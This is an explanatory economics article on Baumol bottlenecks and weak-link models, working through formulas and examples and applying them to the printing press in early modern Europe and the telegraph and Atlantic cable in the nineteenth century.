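# Baumol bottlenecks: why faster information processing has not raised economic growth, and whether AI is different

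## How slow tasks limit the growth of a whole economy

A Baumol bottleneck is an essential part of production that improves slowly and so limits how much an economy gains when other parts improve fast. It is named after William Baumol, an American economist who in the 1960s studied why concerts, schooling and city services kept getting more expensive while factory goods got cheaper. Economists have since combined his account with the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. They use this to explain why large advances in handling information, such as printing, the telegraph and the computer, raised economic growth by much less than one might expect, and they disagree about whether bottlenecks will also limit growth from AI.

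*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) puts long-run American growth at a steady rate of roughly 2% a year per person for 150 years. At that pace, income doubles every 35 years and grows about twentyfold over the whole period. Income fell well below the trend in the Great Depression and returned to it during the war years, but the trend itself stayed the same. Over those 150 years Americans got electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor, the personal computer and the internet. Jones writes, in a passage that the economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces, that none of these seems to have changed the long-run rate. In his starkest example, a desktop computer has about 100 million times the transistors that people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

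The inventions could still raise productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb. Productivity growth rises while homes and factories are switching to electric light and falls back once everybody has it, but output per hour stays higher. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth-rate effect, which is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate.

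Suppose an invention eventually raises output by 20% and takes 30 years to spread. It adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth for those 30 years and nothing afterwards. By contrast, an invention that permanently raised growth from 2% to 3% would make income more than four times higher after 150 years than it would otherwise have been. Many inventions in American history may have had a temporary effect on growth like the light bulb's, but none obviously raised growth permanently.

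### The string quartet and the factory

Baumol came to the subject by studying the finances of orchestras and theatres. Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, observed that output per hour of work had risen by about 2% a year across the American economy for half a century. Live performance had little room for such gains because the performer's labour is itself the product. Their best-known example, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. It needs four players, so each performance still takes three hours of labour.

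In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), Baumol turned this observation into a model of a whole economy. The model has two sectors, and labour is the only cost. Output per hour of work stays the same in the stagnant sector and grows at a constant rate, r, in the progressive sector. Workers can change jobs, so both sectors have to pay about the same wage. Baumol assumes this wage rises at the same rate as productivity in the progressive sector.

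Suppose r is 2%. The factory pays its workers 2% more each year and gets 2% more goods out of each hour, so the cost of an item stays the same. The quartet also has to pay its players 2% more, or they will eventually leave to work in the factory, but it gets no more music out of each hour. A concert therefore becomes 2% more expensive every year relative to goods. Even if the quartet is well managed, the relative price doubles in 35 years and rises about sevenfold in a century. This rise in relative price is called the cost disease, or Baumol effect.

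What happens next depends on how much people want the stagnant product. If they always spend the same fraction of their income on it, they get less and less of it relative to everything else. Baumol thought this had already happened to stately houses, whose running costs had put off even the wealthy. But suppose people insist on having the two products in constant proportion, perhaps because the government subsidises one of them, or because they need it and will pay what it costs. Then labour has to move out of the progressive sector and into the stagnant one, year after year, and the growth of the whole economy slows. Baumol derives the rate as

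growth = r / (1 + K × e^(rt))

where t is the number of years that have passed and K is the number of stagnant-sector workers per progressive-sector worker at the start. The formula is less forbidding than it looks, since 1 / (1 + K × e^(rt)) is simply the progressive sector's share of the labour force. Growth equals the rate of progress in the progressive sector multiplied by the share of people who still work there. With r at 2% and the workforce evenly split at the start, the economy grows at 1% a year to begin with, at 0.67% after 35 years, at 0.40% after 70 and at 0.22% after 105.

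Baumol held that an activity belongs to one sector or the other mainly because of its technological structure, and only slightly because of historical accident. He regarded this premise as essential, but it is also the one most open to challenge. He allowed for differences of degree, since the jet aeroplane had made a travelling lecturer more productive and broadcasting had created a close substitute for the concert. Peter Albin, an economist who reviewed the 1966 book, thought the point about substitutes deserved more attention, because recording and broadcasting had hugely multiplied the audience for each hour of a performer's work.

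Baumol put retailing among the activities that do not allow constant and cumulative productivity gains. Yet Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew by 1.7% a year in American retailing between 1987 and 2017, compared with 1.2% in private business as a whole between 1950 and 2023. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but retailing does not appear to have been inherently stagnant over those decades. A model can treat the stagnant sector as permanent, but anyone applying it to a real economy has to check which activities are in that sector now and whether they will still be there in twenty years.

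### Weak links

Baumol's slowdown depends on people keeping the two outputs in proportion, and his model includes no reason for them to do so. Often the reason is that a good is useless until every step in making it is complete.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) gave this idea its standard form. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, its rubber O-ring seals, malfunction. In Kremer's model, a product requires several tasks, each done by a worker with skill level q, the average fraction of the product's full value that remains after that worker's task. Expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. If ten workers each have a q of 0.95, the product keeps only 60% of its value. Replacing one of them with a perfect worker raises this to 63%, a 5% gain in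 output and the most that improving that task alone can add. Perfecting all ten tasks would raise output by 67%.

Kremer also rules out making up for quality with quantity. Two mediocre chefs do not add up to one good one.

In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, Jones (2011) loosened the assumption by letting the degree to which tasks depend on one another vary. In his example of a sock factory, instructions for making socks are of little use if the owner cannot import knitting machines, the electricity keeps failing, or there is no thread.

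Both papers are about why some countries are so much poorer than others. Neither is about why growth in a rich country stays at 2%, and their conclusions do not automatically apply to that question. Jones warned that complementarity often has smaller effects than one would expect, because firms look for ways around a weak link, and that rich countries have many ways around one. Anyone who argues that a bottleneck limits growth in the United States therefore has to show that it is hard to avoid.

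*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, combines these two ideas. It models the whole economy as a weak-link process in which the weak links are the tasks people still do by hand. As machines make everything else cheap, spending shifts towards those tasks, which is Baumol's cost disease. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

### An office with two tasks

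A small example illustrates most of the mechanism. An office of 100 clerks issues certificates. Each certificate takes an hour of copying and an hour of checking, so 50 clerks copy, 50 check, and the office issues 50 certificates an hour. The office then buys a machine that lets a clerk copy twice as fast.

If every clerk keeps the same job, the copiers now produce 100 certificates an hour but the checkers still get through only 50, so unchecked certificates pile up. The office finishes more certificates only when the manager moves clerks from copying to checking. With 33 clerks copying and 67 checking, each group handles about 67 certificates an hour, a third more than the 50 the office finished before. The manager reassigns clerks again each time better machines arrive.

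| Speed of copying | Share of clerks who copy | Output compared with the start | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.60 | 20% |
| 8 | 11% | 1.78 | 11% |
| Without limit | 0% | 2.00 | |

Output can never pass 2, because a certificate used to take two hours of labour and the hour of checking remains even if copying becomes instantaneous. The percentages in the second and fourth columns match because, when a product needs its tasks in fixed proportions, doubling the speed of one task raises output by exactly the share of labour that the task occupies afterwards. Copying speeds up by the same factor at every step, but each improvement raises output by less because fewer clerks are still copying.

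Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law. In 1967, the same year as Baumol's article, the computer architect Gene Amdahl applied the argument to programs that can only partly run on many processors at once. If the part of a program that takes up a fraction p of the running time becomes k times faster, the whole program becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k) times faster. With p at one half and k at 2, 4 and 8, the formula gives the third column of the table.

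### When one task can make up for another

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. A clerk with a fast copying machine might issue certificates in duplicate and spend less time checking each one, substituting plentiful copying for some of the scarce checking. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, people use σ percent more of it relative to the other.

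The usual way of building σ into a model is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. For two tasks with outputs X₁ and X₂ and weights a₁ and a₂ that add up to 1, total output is

Y = (a₁ × X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂ × X₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

This is a kind of average of the two outputs, and σ governs which end of the range the average leans towards. Jones points out that several familiar averages are special cases. Suppose the weights are equal, the slow task yields 1, and the fast task yields first 100 and then an unlimited amount:

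| σ | Type of average | Y when the fast task yields 100 | Y when the fast task has no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | The smaller of the two | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | | 30.25 | No limit |
| Very large | Ordinary mean | 50.5 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements and the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. A huge X₂ then contributes almost nothing to the sum, so the slow task sets a ceiling on output. As the fast task improves, its cost share (its fraction of total spending) falls, because a 1% drop in its price raises the quantity bought by less than 1%. The slow task's share rises, which is the cost disease.

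When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, the price and quantity effects cancel, so each task's share of spending stays constant. A task with a tenth of all spending that improves by 5% a year then adds half a percentage point to annual growth indefinitely, and Baumol's slowdown does not occur.

When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the tasks are good substitutes. Users switch heavily to whichever is cheaper, so the fast task takes a growing share of spending and the whole economy's growth rate rises towards that of the fast task.

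The whole bottleneck argument depends on σ being below 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite a meta-analysis with a mean estimate of 0.3 and two recent papers with estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. These estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour and do not directly measure how easily copying replaces checking. Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on σ because firms can hand a task over from workers to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. This reasoning is sensible but depends on their model being right. The value of σ surely also depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks and how much time people have to adjust. An office that has to check certificates this month may find in ten years that it can do without them.

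### What a perfect machine is worth

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some group of tasks. If σ is below 1, the gain is finite. To derive its size, let s be the cost share of those tasks beforehand, and let e be the exponent (σ−1)/σ, which is negative.

In a competitive market, each task's cost share equals its term in the sum divided by Y^e. The tasks that do not improve have a combined share of 1 − s, so their terms add up to (1 − s) × Y^e. Now let the other tasks become infinitely productive. Because e is negative, their terms go to zero and drop out. The new output, Y′, therefore satisfies

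Y′^e = (1 − s) × Y^e

and solving for the ratio gives

Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti derive this formula, which assumes that nothing else changes and, in particular, that the labour and equipment once used for the improved tasks now sit idle. This is like the office before the manager moves anybody.

If those inputs all move to the remaining tasks, the gain is larger. Suppose that every task uses the same kind of input. The remaining tasks employed a fraction 1 − s of it before and can now have all of it, so their output rises by a further factor of 1/(1−s). Multiplying the two effects adds 1 to the exponent:

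Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

As σ approaches 0, the exponent in this second formula approaches 1 and the gain approaches 1/(1−s), the limit in Amdahl's law. For the office, s is one half, so the gain is a factor of 2, as in the table. In the idle version, the exponent approaches 0 and the gain disappears, as in the example where unchecked certificates pile up.

The choice between the two formulas makes a great deal of difference:

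| σ | s = 10%, inputs idle | s = 10%, inputs move | s = 50%, inputs idle | s = 50%, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.37 | 1.52 | 8.00 | 16.00 |

For a task with a small cost share, the gain is about 1/σ times as large when the freed inputs move to other tasks as when they stay idle, or more than three times as large if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti assume the inputs stay idle when they calculate how much infinitely productive software would add to American output, so their answer leaves out whatever the freed programmers would produce in other work.

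Which version fits better depends mostly on how much time has passed. In the first year after a breakthrough, most people are still in their old jobs, and many of the machines they used have no other use. Over a generation nearly everyone can move, but a former copying clerk may be worse at checking than existing checkers, in which case the second formula overstates the gain. Neither formula counts the extra buildings and equipment that a richer economy would build. Jones shows the standard calculation for this, in which capital earns a third of income and doubling productivity eventually raises output by a factor of 2.8.

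The calculations in the table are also very sensitive to σ. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.75 turns a 35% gain into an eightfold one for the same half of the economy. Published estimates of capital-labour substitution already range from 0.3 to 0.7, so a forecast that depends on one particular value deserves some suspicion.

### Small, shrinking or stuck

People who say that bottlenecks kept some technology from raising growth may have any of three quite different things in mind.

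One is that the industry was small to begin with. According to Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, a small improvement in one industry raises the whole economy's productivity by the size of the improvement multiplied by the industry's sales as a fraction of GDP. If an industry with sales worth 2% of GDP becomes 10% more productive, the economy gains 0.2%. The theorem uses sales, and not just the industry's own contribution to GDP, because a cheaper input helps every firm that buys it. Jones puts the goods that firms buy from one another at about half of gross output, which makes total sales roughly twice GDP. A 1% improvement in every industry at once therefore raises GDP by about 2%.

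This result does not depend on a bottleneck, because the theorem holds whether tasks are complements or substitutes. A small industry has a small effect in either case.

However, Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, and the technologies of interest brought enormous ones. For changes that large, Baumol's claim that an industry's share of costs shrinks as its product gets cheaper becomes important. Suppose an industry with 10% of all costs becomes eight times as productive. If its share stayed at 10%, total output would rise by 23%. If the economy needs the product in fixed proportion to everything else, output rises by just under 10%, even after workers have moved to where they are most useful. The industry's cost share falls to 1.4%, so judging its importance by its final share would understate how much it had contributed to growth.

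The remaining claim is that the improved step had to wait for another one. The clerks copy faster, but the certificates pile up waiting for the next step. The gain comes only when the labour, equipment or rules around the new machine change, which may take a long time. Jones notes that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years, although such delays also have more ordinary causes, such as old equipment that still works. If the other step cannot expand at all, because there is no more land or nobody will issue a permit, the gain never comes.

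Complementarity causes both the shrinking cost share and the waiting, but the two differ in whether inputs can move and in the evidence they leave. An industry that was always small has a low cost share before its prices start to fall. Under Baumol's effect, the share starts higher and falls along with the price, while workers find jobs elsewhere. Waiting produces queues and idle capacity ahead of some other step, and output jumps when that step's capacity expands. If a product's price collapses and its cost share holds steady, σ is probably close to 1 for that product, and a bottleneck is the wrong explanation for any disappointing results that followed.

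All of this can be true of the same technology at different times, but the practical advice differs. Reorganising the office clears the pile of certificates, though it doesn't change how little an industry can add to growth when it accounts for 2% of the economy.

### Why growth has not died away

Baumol's model predicts a far larger slowdown in growth than has occurred in the United States. Suppose the workforce had been evenly split between the progressive and stagnant sectors 150 years ago, and productivity in the progressive sector had grown at 4% a year, so that the whole economy started out growing at the familiar 2%. If the two sectors' outputs stayed in constant proportion, Baumol's formula implies that growth would have fallen to 1% within 28 years and to about 0.01% by now.

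In a less strict version, with σ above zero but still below 1, growth still falls towards the rate at which the slowest essential tasks improve, but it takes longer to do so. Assuming that those tasks improve at 2% a year would avoid this result, but it would contradict the premise that they are stagnant, as in the case of the quartet, which still needs three hours.

Bottlenecks may therefore explain why no single invention lifted growth above 2%. Economists have offered several separate explanations for why growth stayed as high as 2%.

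Nicholas Oulton argued in 2001 that Baumol had the wrong services in mind. Much of the labour that left manufacturing went into accounting, business services and similar work, which is sold largely to other firms. If accountants improve even slightly each year, the firms that hire them gain from that in addition to their own improvements, so a shift of workers into accounting can raise the growth of the whole economy. This applies only to services that improve and that other firms buy, which excludes concerts. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* compares the argument with the empirical studies and also discusses an older problem, that the productivity of services is hard to measure. Some of the apparent stagnation may therefore be measurement error.

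Jones raises the gloomier possibility that growth would have slowed without the great inventions. On this view, electricity, the engine and the computer each supplied a level effect, and each arrived in time to replace one that was running out. If each invention adds 20% over 30 years, as in the made-up example, an economy would need three or four under way at any moment to sustain 2% growth. Steady growth would then have depended on a succession of new inventions, with no guarantee that the next would arrive in time.

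The most direct answer from the weak-link model is that some slow tasks speed up, as retailing did. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can settle at a steady rate if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so that some bottlenecks always remain but their number keeps falling.

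## The printing press in Europe, 1450 to 1600

Before 1450, a European who wanted another copy of a book usually had to pay somebody to write it out. According to *A Farewell to Alms* (Clark 2006), a copyist doing plain work wrote about 3,000 words a day, so a Bible took 136 days and a 250-page book about 37. Johannes Gutenberg's press, which began operating in Mainz around 1450, replaced the pen with reusable metal letters. Once a printer had set a page in type, each further copy needed only ink, paper and a pull of the press.

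Book prices fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, cites two price series. In Gregory Clark's English series, the real price fell by 75% between 1450 and 1530, then settled at about a third of its level before Gutenberg. In the historian Jan Luiten van Zanden's Dutch series, it fell by two-thirds by 1500, then roughly halved over the next three centuries. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* notes that Clark found only 32 English prices from before 1450, so the starting level of his series is uncertain.

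The labour of copying fell much further than the price. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course and effects of advanced AI and examines past technologies for comparison, mentions an estimate of a 341-fold drop. If copying became almost free and the price still fell only to a third, then paper, binding and the rest of the work must have made up something like a third of the cost of a manuscript. This is the certificate office again, inside a single product. (Print was also smaller than handwriting and so saved paper, which means copying's own share of the old cost was probably a little under two-thirds.)

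Books therefore stayed expensive. The Swiss National Museum's *Book Printing in Europe* (2017) reports that a four-volume Bible printed in Nuremberg in 1485 cost six guilders, when a journeyman earned about one guilder a month.

### What printing left alone

Most people in 1500 spent their income on food, clothing and shelter, and printing did little to make any of these cheaper. Clark finds no measurable productivity growth in English farming before the Industrial Revolution. Hoffman, Jacks and colleagues (2002) find that food and fuel became more expensive between 1500 and 1800, while luxuries became cheaper. This pattern is consistent with the cost disease, but a growing population on a fixed amount of land would produce it even without printing.

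Transporting books did not get cheaper. Dittmar cites contracts from the late 1500s in which a journey of about 360 km added 20% to the price of a book. In another case, transporting and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Printers often found it easier to reset the type for a popular work than to ship copies.

Industrial know-how also continued to travel mainly with skilled workers. Printers, for example, cast type from a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and the recipe was a trade secret. Most of the men who set up Europe's first presses had learned it from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. The earliest known printed instructions for casting type date from 1540, ninety years after the invention of the press.

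The wages of craftsmen fit this account. *De timmerman, de boekdrukker en het ontstaan van de Europese kenniseconomie* (Van Zanden, 2005) compares the pay of carpenters and masons with that of unskilled building workers. In north-western Europe the craftsmen earned 50 to 60% more, and the gap stayed about the same from 1450 to 1914. If books had made a carpenter's training much quicker, more people would probably have trained and the gap would probably have narrowed. This is only indirect evidence, because interest rates and the demand for buildings also affect the gap. But apprentice carpenters in England also still served about seven years with a master.

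### How much books could add to national income

In a 2001 working paper, *The Secret History of the Industrial Revolution*, Clark argued that printing's effect on the whole economy was "unmeasurably small". According to Dittmar, Clark's reasons were that the book trade was tiny and that demand for books did not respond much to price.

According to Clark's later book, England produced about 20,000 volumes a year in the first decade of the 1500s, worth about 0.02% of national income. By the 1550s it produced 100,000 volumes a year, worth 0.11%. Clark also estimates productivity in book production by dividing a building craftsman's wage by the price of a standard book. On this measure, productivity grew by 2.6% a year from the 1450s to the 1550s, as fast as in cotton textiles during the Industrial Revolution.

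These numbers are rough. Growth of 2.6% a year compounds to a 13-fold rise over a century, far more than a fall in price to a third or a quarter would suggest. And if books were getting cheaper relative to incomes in the early 1500s, their share of income should have grown distinctly less than the number of volumes, but both grew about fivefold. It is safest to treat the shares as accurate only to an order of magnitude and to try both the slow and the fast estimate of progress.

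Hulten's theorem is exact only for small improvements and this one was large, so the calculation has to add up the gains from many small steps. If the share stays constant, the total gain is the share times the natural logarithm of the factor by which books became cheaper. The logarithm is about 1.1 for a factor of 3 and 2.6 for a factor of 13.

| Books as a share of national income | Gain if books became 3 times cheaper | Gain if books became 13 times cheaper |
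|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| 0.11% | 0.12% | 0.28% |

Even the largest of these gains is under 0.3% of national income, spread over a hundred years. Clark estimates that English efficiency grew 0.2% a year between 1600 and 1760. At that rate, the economy would have matched the largest gain in about seventeen months.

England may be an unfair test because printing was less widespread there. By 1500, only three English cities had a press, compared with 40 in Germany and 56 in Italy. But even if books had ten times the English share somewhere on the Continent, the largest gain would still be below 3% in a century, or about 0.03% a year. Mokyr (2020) similarly argues in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?* that inventions before the Industrial Revolution, such as the press, which put scribes out of work, were not powerful enough to change the very slow growth of the time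 by much.

The book industry's small size is enough to explain why printing had little effect on economic growth, so no bottleneck is needed. Books started with a minute share of spending, which then rose, whereas Baumol's effect would require a substantial share that fell as books got cheaper. Taken at face value, the rise means demand for books was elastic, which also fits poorly with Clark's second reason.

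Two dates are too few to estimate a precise elasticity, and most of the fall in prices came before the first one.

Demand for books was also rising for other reasons, such as the spread of schools and, after 1517, the Reformation. The historians Eltjo Buringh and van Zanden, whom AI Impacts quotes, argue that falling prices also increased demand, because readers bought more books and people had more reason to learn to read.

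### The cities that had presses

The share of spending that goes to books measures what buyers pay, so it leaves out spillovers, the benefits to people who paid the printer nothing. A merchant might buy an arithmetic manual, for instance, and teach its methods to his partners and apprentices.

Dittmar looked for such benefits in the growth of cities. Hardly any income figures exist for individual cities from this period, so he used population instead, reasoning that people moved to places that were doing well. Historical sources identify 205 cities with a press by 1500. Dittmar compared the growth of these cities with that of others, allowing for differences in size, location, political status and institutions. The printing cities had no significant advantage between 1400 and 1500, but between 1500 and 1600 they grew by about 20 percentage points more than similar cities.

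Printers may simply have picked cities with good prospects. To deal with this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument, a factor that affected whether a city got a press but should not otherwise have affected its growth. The men who knew how to print set out from Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get an early press. Cities near Mainz grew significantly faster than distant ones after printing began, but not before. Distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg gave no significant result.

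With the instrument, the estimated advantage rises to 78 percentage points. Dittmar's headline finding is that cities with early presses grew 60% faster. The estimate is imprecise, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The standard error is half the size of the estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a tripling of population.

Nearly all the gain was in ports. Among cities without a port, those with presses grew only slightly faster, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Among ports, the estimates imply that a press made a city about four times as big by 1600 as it would otherwise have been. Dittmar argues that printing spread commercial skills, which were worth most where goods could be shipped cheaply by water. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into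 trade, and hundreds of merchants' manuals followed, with lessons on interest, currency conversion and bookkeeping.

This is the best evidence for a weak link in the printing case. A merchant who cannot afford to move a cargo gains little from knowing how to calculate the profit on it. But the comparison covers only 16 ports with presses and 29 without. It also does not use the instrument, so some of the difference could arise because printers chose promising ports.

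Later work on the contents of books supports the idea that useful knowledge mattered for growth. *Knowledge and Growth* (Queiró, 2018) used records of 5.5 million books published in ten countries between 1450 and 1800 to test whether cities grew faster after publishing more. Books on technology and finance predicted growth most strongly, while religion and literature, which made up most of the output, did not reliably predict it. Only 12% of the records give a subject, and books on technology and business became common only in the 1700s, so the evidence is weaker for the sixteenth century than for the eighteenth.

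Some spillovers were harmful. In the Netherlands, printing cities grew more slowly than others between 1500 and 1600, during wars between Catholics and Protestants. Dittmar notes that print helped spread the Reformation and that the resulting conflict may have cancelled some of print's economic benefits.

### Why national income could stay flat

Faster growth in some cities does not necessarily mean faster growth overall. If 1,000 people move from one town of 10,000 to another of the same size, the first shrinks by 10% and the second grows by 10%, a gap of 20 percentage points with no change in the total population. In this period, more people died in cities than were born there, so cities could grow only through migration.

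Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century. He assumes that presses did not slow the growth of cities without them, and offers some evidence for this. In that case, the people who moved to cities because of printing would have come from the countryside, and the economy would have gained if they became more productive after moving.

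By enlarging cities, printing probably added little to national output. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the population lived in cities and that moving to one raised a person's output by half. Dittmar's lower figure implies that printing made the urban population about 5% larger by 1600. An extra 0.5% of all people would then have lived in cities, raising national output by about 0.25%. His upper figure gives a gain of about 1%. The calculation omits any benefit to people who already lived in the cities, which could be larger, but it shows how a large difference between cities can have little effect on a mostly rural economy.

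Population growth could also offset any gain in income per person. Before 1800, when an economy produced more, its population usually grew, and sharing the same land among more people pushed incomes back down. Economists call this the Malthusian trap, after Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798. Clark (2000), in *Too Much Revolution*, finds that for at least 400 years before 1650, English real wages fell whenever population rose.

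Real wages fell in most of Europe in the centuries after Gutenberg. Yet Baten and van Zanden, in *Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth*, found that countries producing more books per person had better wage growth afterwards, after controlling for farmland per farm worker and several other factors. Printing may therefore have softened the decline, an effect that is hard to see in the raw figures. However, their sample covers only a handful of countries, and book production may partly reflect other strengths, such as good schools.

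The Malthusian trap can explain why printing did not visibly raise income per person, but not why it had no visible effect on measures of efficiency, which already account for the number of workers and the amount of land. Those measures are too noisy to reveal a small effect. Clark estimates that English efficiency was 55% of its 1860s level around 1300 and 88% around 1450, and he calls the swings before 1600 mysterious. An effect of 2 or 3%, about ten times what the spending on books implies, could easily go undetected in such a series.

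## The telegraph, 1840s to 1870s

Printing made information cheap to copy, but a printed page travelled no faster than any other cargo. The electric telegraph, which sends messages as pulses of current along a wire, let news travel faster than goods. Samuel Morse opened an experimental line between Baltimore and Washington in 1844, and by 1851 American companies had put up more than 21,000 miles of wire. Most messages were about goods, which still moved by ship, cart or rail.

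The time a telegram saved depended on what it replaced. Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry* puts the journey from New York to Chicago at about six weeks in 1800, three weeks in 1830 and two days in 1860. The railway had therefore already removed most of the delay on this route. Across the Atlantic the alternative was a steamship, which usually took about ten days and could take three weeks in bad weather.

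The telegraph industry, like the book industry, was small from the start. Western Union, which had over 90% of the American market, carried 5.8 million messages in 1867 at an average price of $1.09, for about $6 million in revenue. That was roughly 0.1% of national income, which was several billion dollars. By 1900 the price had fallen to 30 cents, but the company carried 63 million messages and its revenue from them had tripled. Spending on books had also risen as their price fell. But telegraph customers may have gained far more than they paid, and the best evidence on that comes from the cotton trade.

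### Cotton before and after the Atlantic cable

Cotton was the United States' most important export to Britain. Merchants bought it at the New York exchange, shipped it to Liverpool and sold it there to the mills. Their profit depended on the Liverpool price on the day the cargo arrived. Before the cable, a merchant's latest news from Liverpool was about ten days old and his cargo needed roughly another ten days to get there, so he had to forecast the price about 20 days ahead. The cable cut this to about 11 days, but could not cut it further because the ships were no faster.

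*Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) gives an example from 1865. On 30 September, strong demand from the mills and a downward correction to the estimate of local stocks pushed the Liverpool cotton price up by 12% within two days. A steamer reached New York on 2 October with news from 23 September, before the rise. Merchants in New York learned of the rise only on 9 October, when the local price jumped and they shipped an unusually large quantity.

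Steinwender measured the cable's effect using daily prices, shipments, freight rates and news arrivals from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury*. Her data cover 604 working days, from a year before the cable opened on 28 July 1866 to a year after. Both exchanges quoted the same grade of cotton. The timing of the opening was close to accidental, since four earlier attempts over almost ten years had failed and few people expected the fifth to succeed.

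| | Year before the cable | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in news between the two cities, working days | 10.0 | 1.3 | −87% |
| New York price, pence per pound | 15.6 | 11.5 | −26% |
| Liverpool price minus New York price, pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 | −35% |
| Variance of that gap | 3.36 | 0.25 | −93% |
| Daily exports from New York to Liverpool, bales | 460 | 632 | +37% |
| Variance of daily exports, in thousands of bales squared | 0.29 | 0.62 | +114% |

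Exports varied more because merchants could now respond to demand. They shipped more when Liverpool was short of cotton and less when it had plenty, which kept the price gap steadier.

The first year of data began only three months after the American Civil War ended, so something other than the cable might have calmed the market. Steinwender therefore also used smaller changes in the speed of news, which occurred when weather delayed steamers before July 1866 and when the cable broke down afterwards. Each extra day of delay raised the variance of the price gap by about 23%. She also found that, before the cable, New York prices followed the Liverpool price brought by the last steamer and did not respond to the previous day's price, which nobody in New York yet knew. After the cable, they followed the telegraphed price rather than the older one.

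The evidence that the gap became steadier is stronger than the evidence that it shrank. Cotton became cheaper as supply recovered from the war, and the average gap narrowed only from 16% to 14% of the New York price. Steinwender prefers to measure the gap in pence because shippers charged mostly by weight. The estimate of the rise in average exports is also imprecise, and her basic model predicts an increase of only about 4%. The prediction comes close to the observed 37% only if merchants had previously demanded extra profit to cover their risk.

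### What the cable was worth

When a merchant guesses wrong, some cotton ends up where people value it less. Economists call the lost value a deadweight loss. Steinwender derives a minimum for it:

loss = gap² / (2 × (b_D + b_S))

Here the gap is the Liverpool price on arrival minus both the earlier New York price and the cost of transport. b_D and b_S measure how steeply prices respond to quantity in the two markets. The formula squares the gap, so large gaps cause disproportionately more waste. For example, a gap of 2 pence one day and none the next causes twice as much waste as a steady gap of 1 penny. This is why about three-quarters of the estimated benefit comes from the fall in variance.

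The annual loss fell from about £838,000 to £109,000. The saving equals 8% of the value of the cotton exports, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 13%. Steinwender also estimates the saving at 3% of all American exports, assuming that other cotton ports gained as much as New York and that no other product gained.

American exports in these years were probably worth 5 to 10% of national income. If so, the gain was 0.15 to 0.3% of national income. At the long-run American growth rate of 2% a year, income per person rises by that much in one or two months. Even this overstates the American gain, since British mills and their customers received part of the benefit.

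The gain was small partly because bad information had cost so little. Before the cable, it caused a loss of just under 10% of the value of the cotton exports, compared with an ideal in which merchants foresaw demand perfectly. The cable removed 87% of that loss, so the slow ships did little to limit the benefit of faster news. But even with perfect foresight, merchants would still have had to pay for growing the cotton and carrying it across the ocean.

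Steinwender's estimate leaves out some later benefits. Merchants began trading cotton futures (contracts for later delivery), and Liverpool's cotton stocks, measured annually, eventually fell by about half. These benefits could make the total several times larger, but even a fivefold increase would bring the top of the range to only 1.5% of income.

*The Gains from Improved Market Efficiency* (Ejrnæs and Persson, 2006) compares weekly wheat prices in Chicago and Liverpool in 1857–62 and 1883–89. When the two prices moved out of line, half of the discrepancy disappeared in 4.2 weeks in the early period and in 1.7 weeks in the later one. The paper also estimates how much trade was lost while prices were out of line. The loss fell from 5.7 to 2.1% of normal trade if supply and demand respond weakly to price, and from 14.8 to 5.4% if they respond more strongly. Better information therefore raised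 trade by 3.6 to 9.4% of its normal level.

The 8% for cotton is a gain in value, but this figure for wheat is additional trade, and most of the value of that trade pays for growing and moving the wheat. If trade rises by 10% and the extra wheat is worth 5% more to buyers than it costs to supply, the gain is half a percent of the value of the trade. In the published version of the paper, *The gains from improved market efficiency*, Ejrnæs and Persson (2010) do add that deadweight losses fell significantly.

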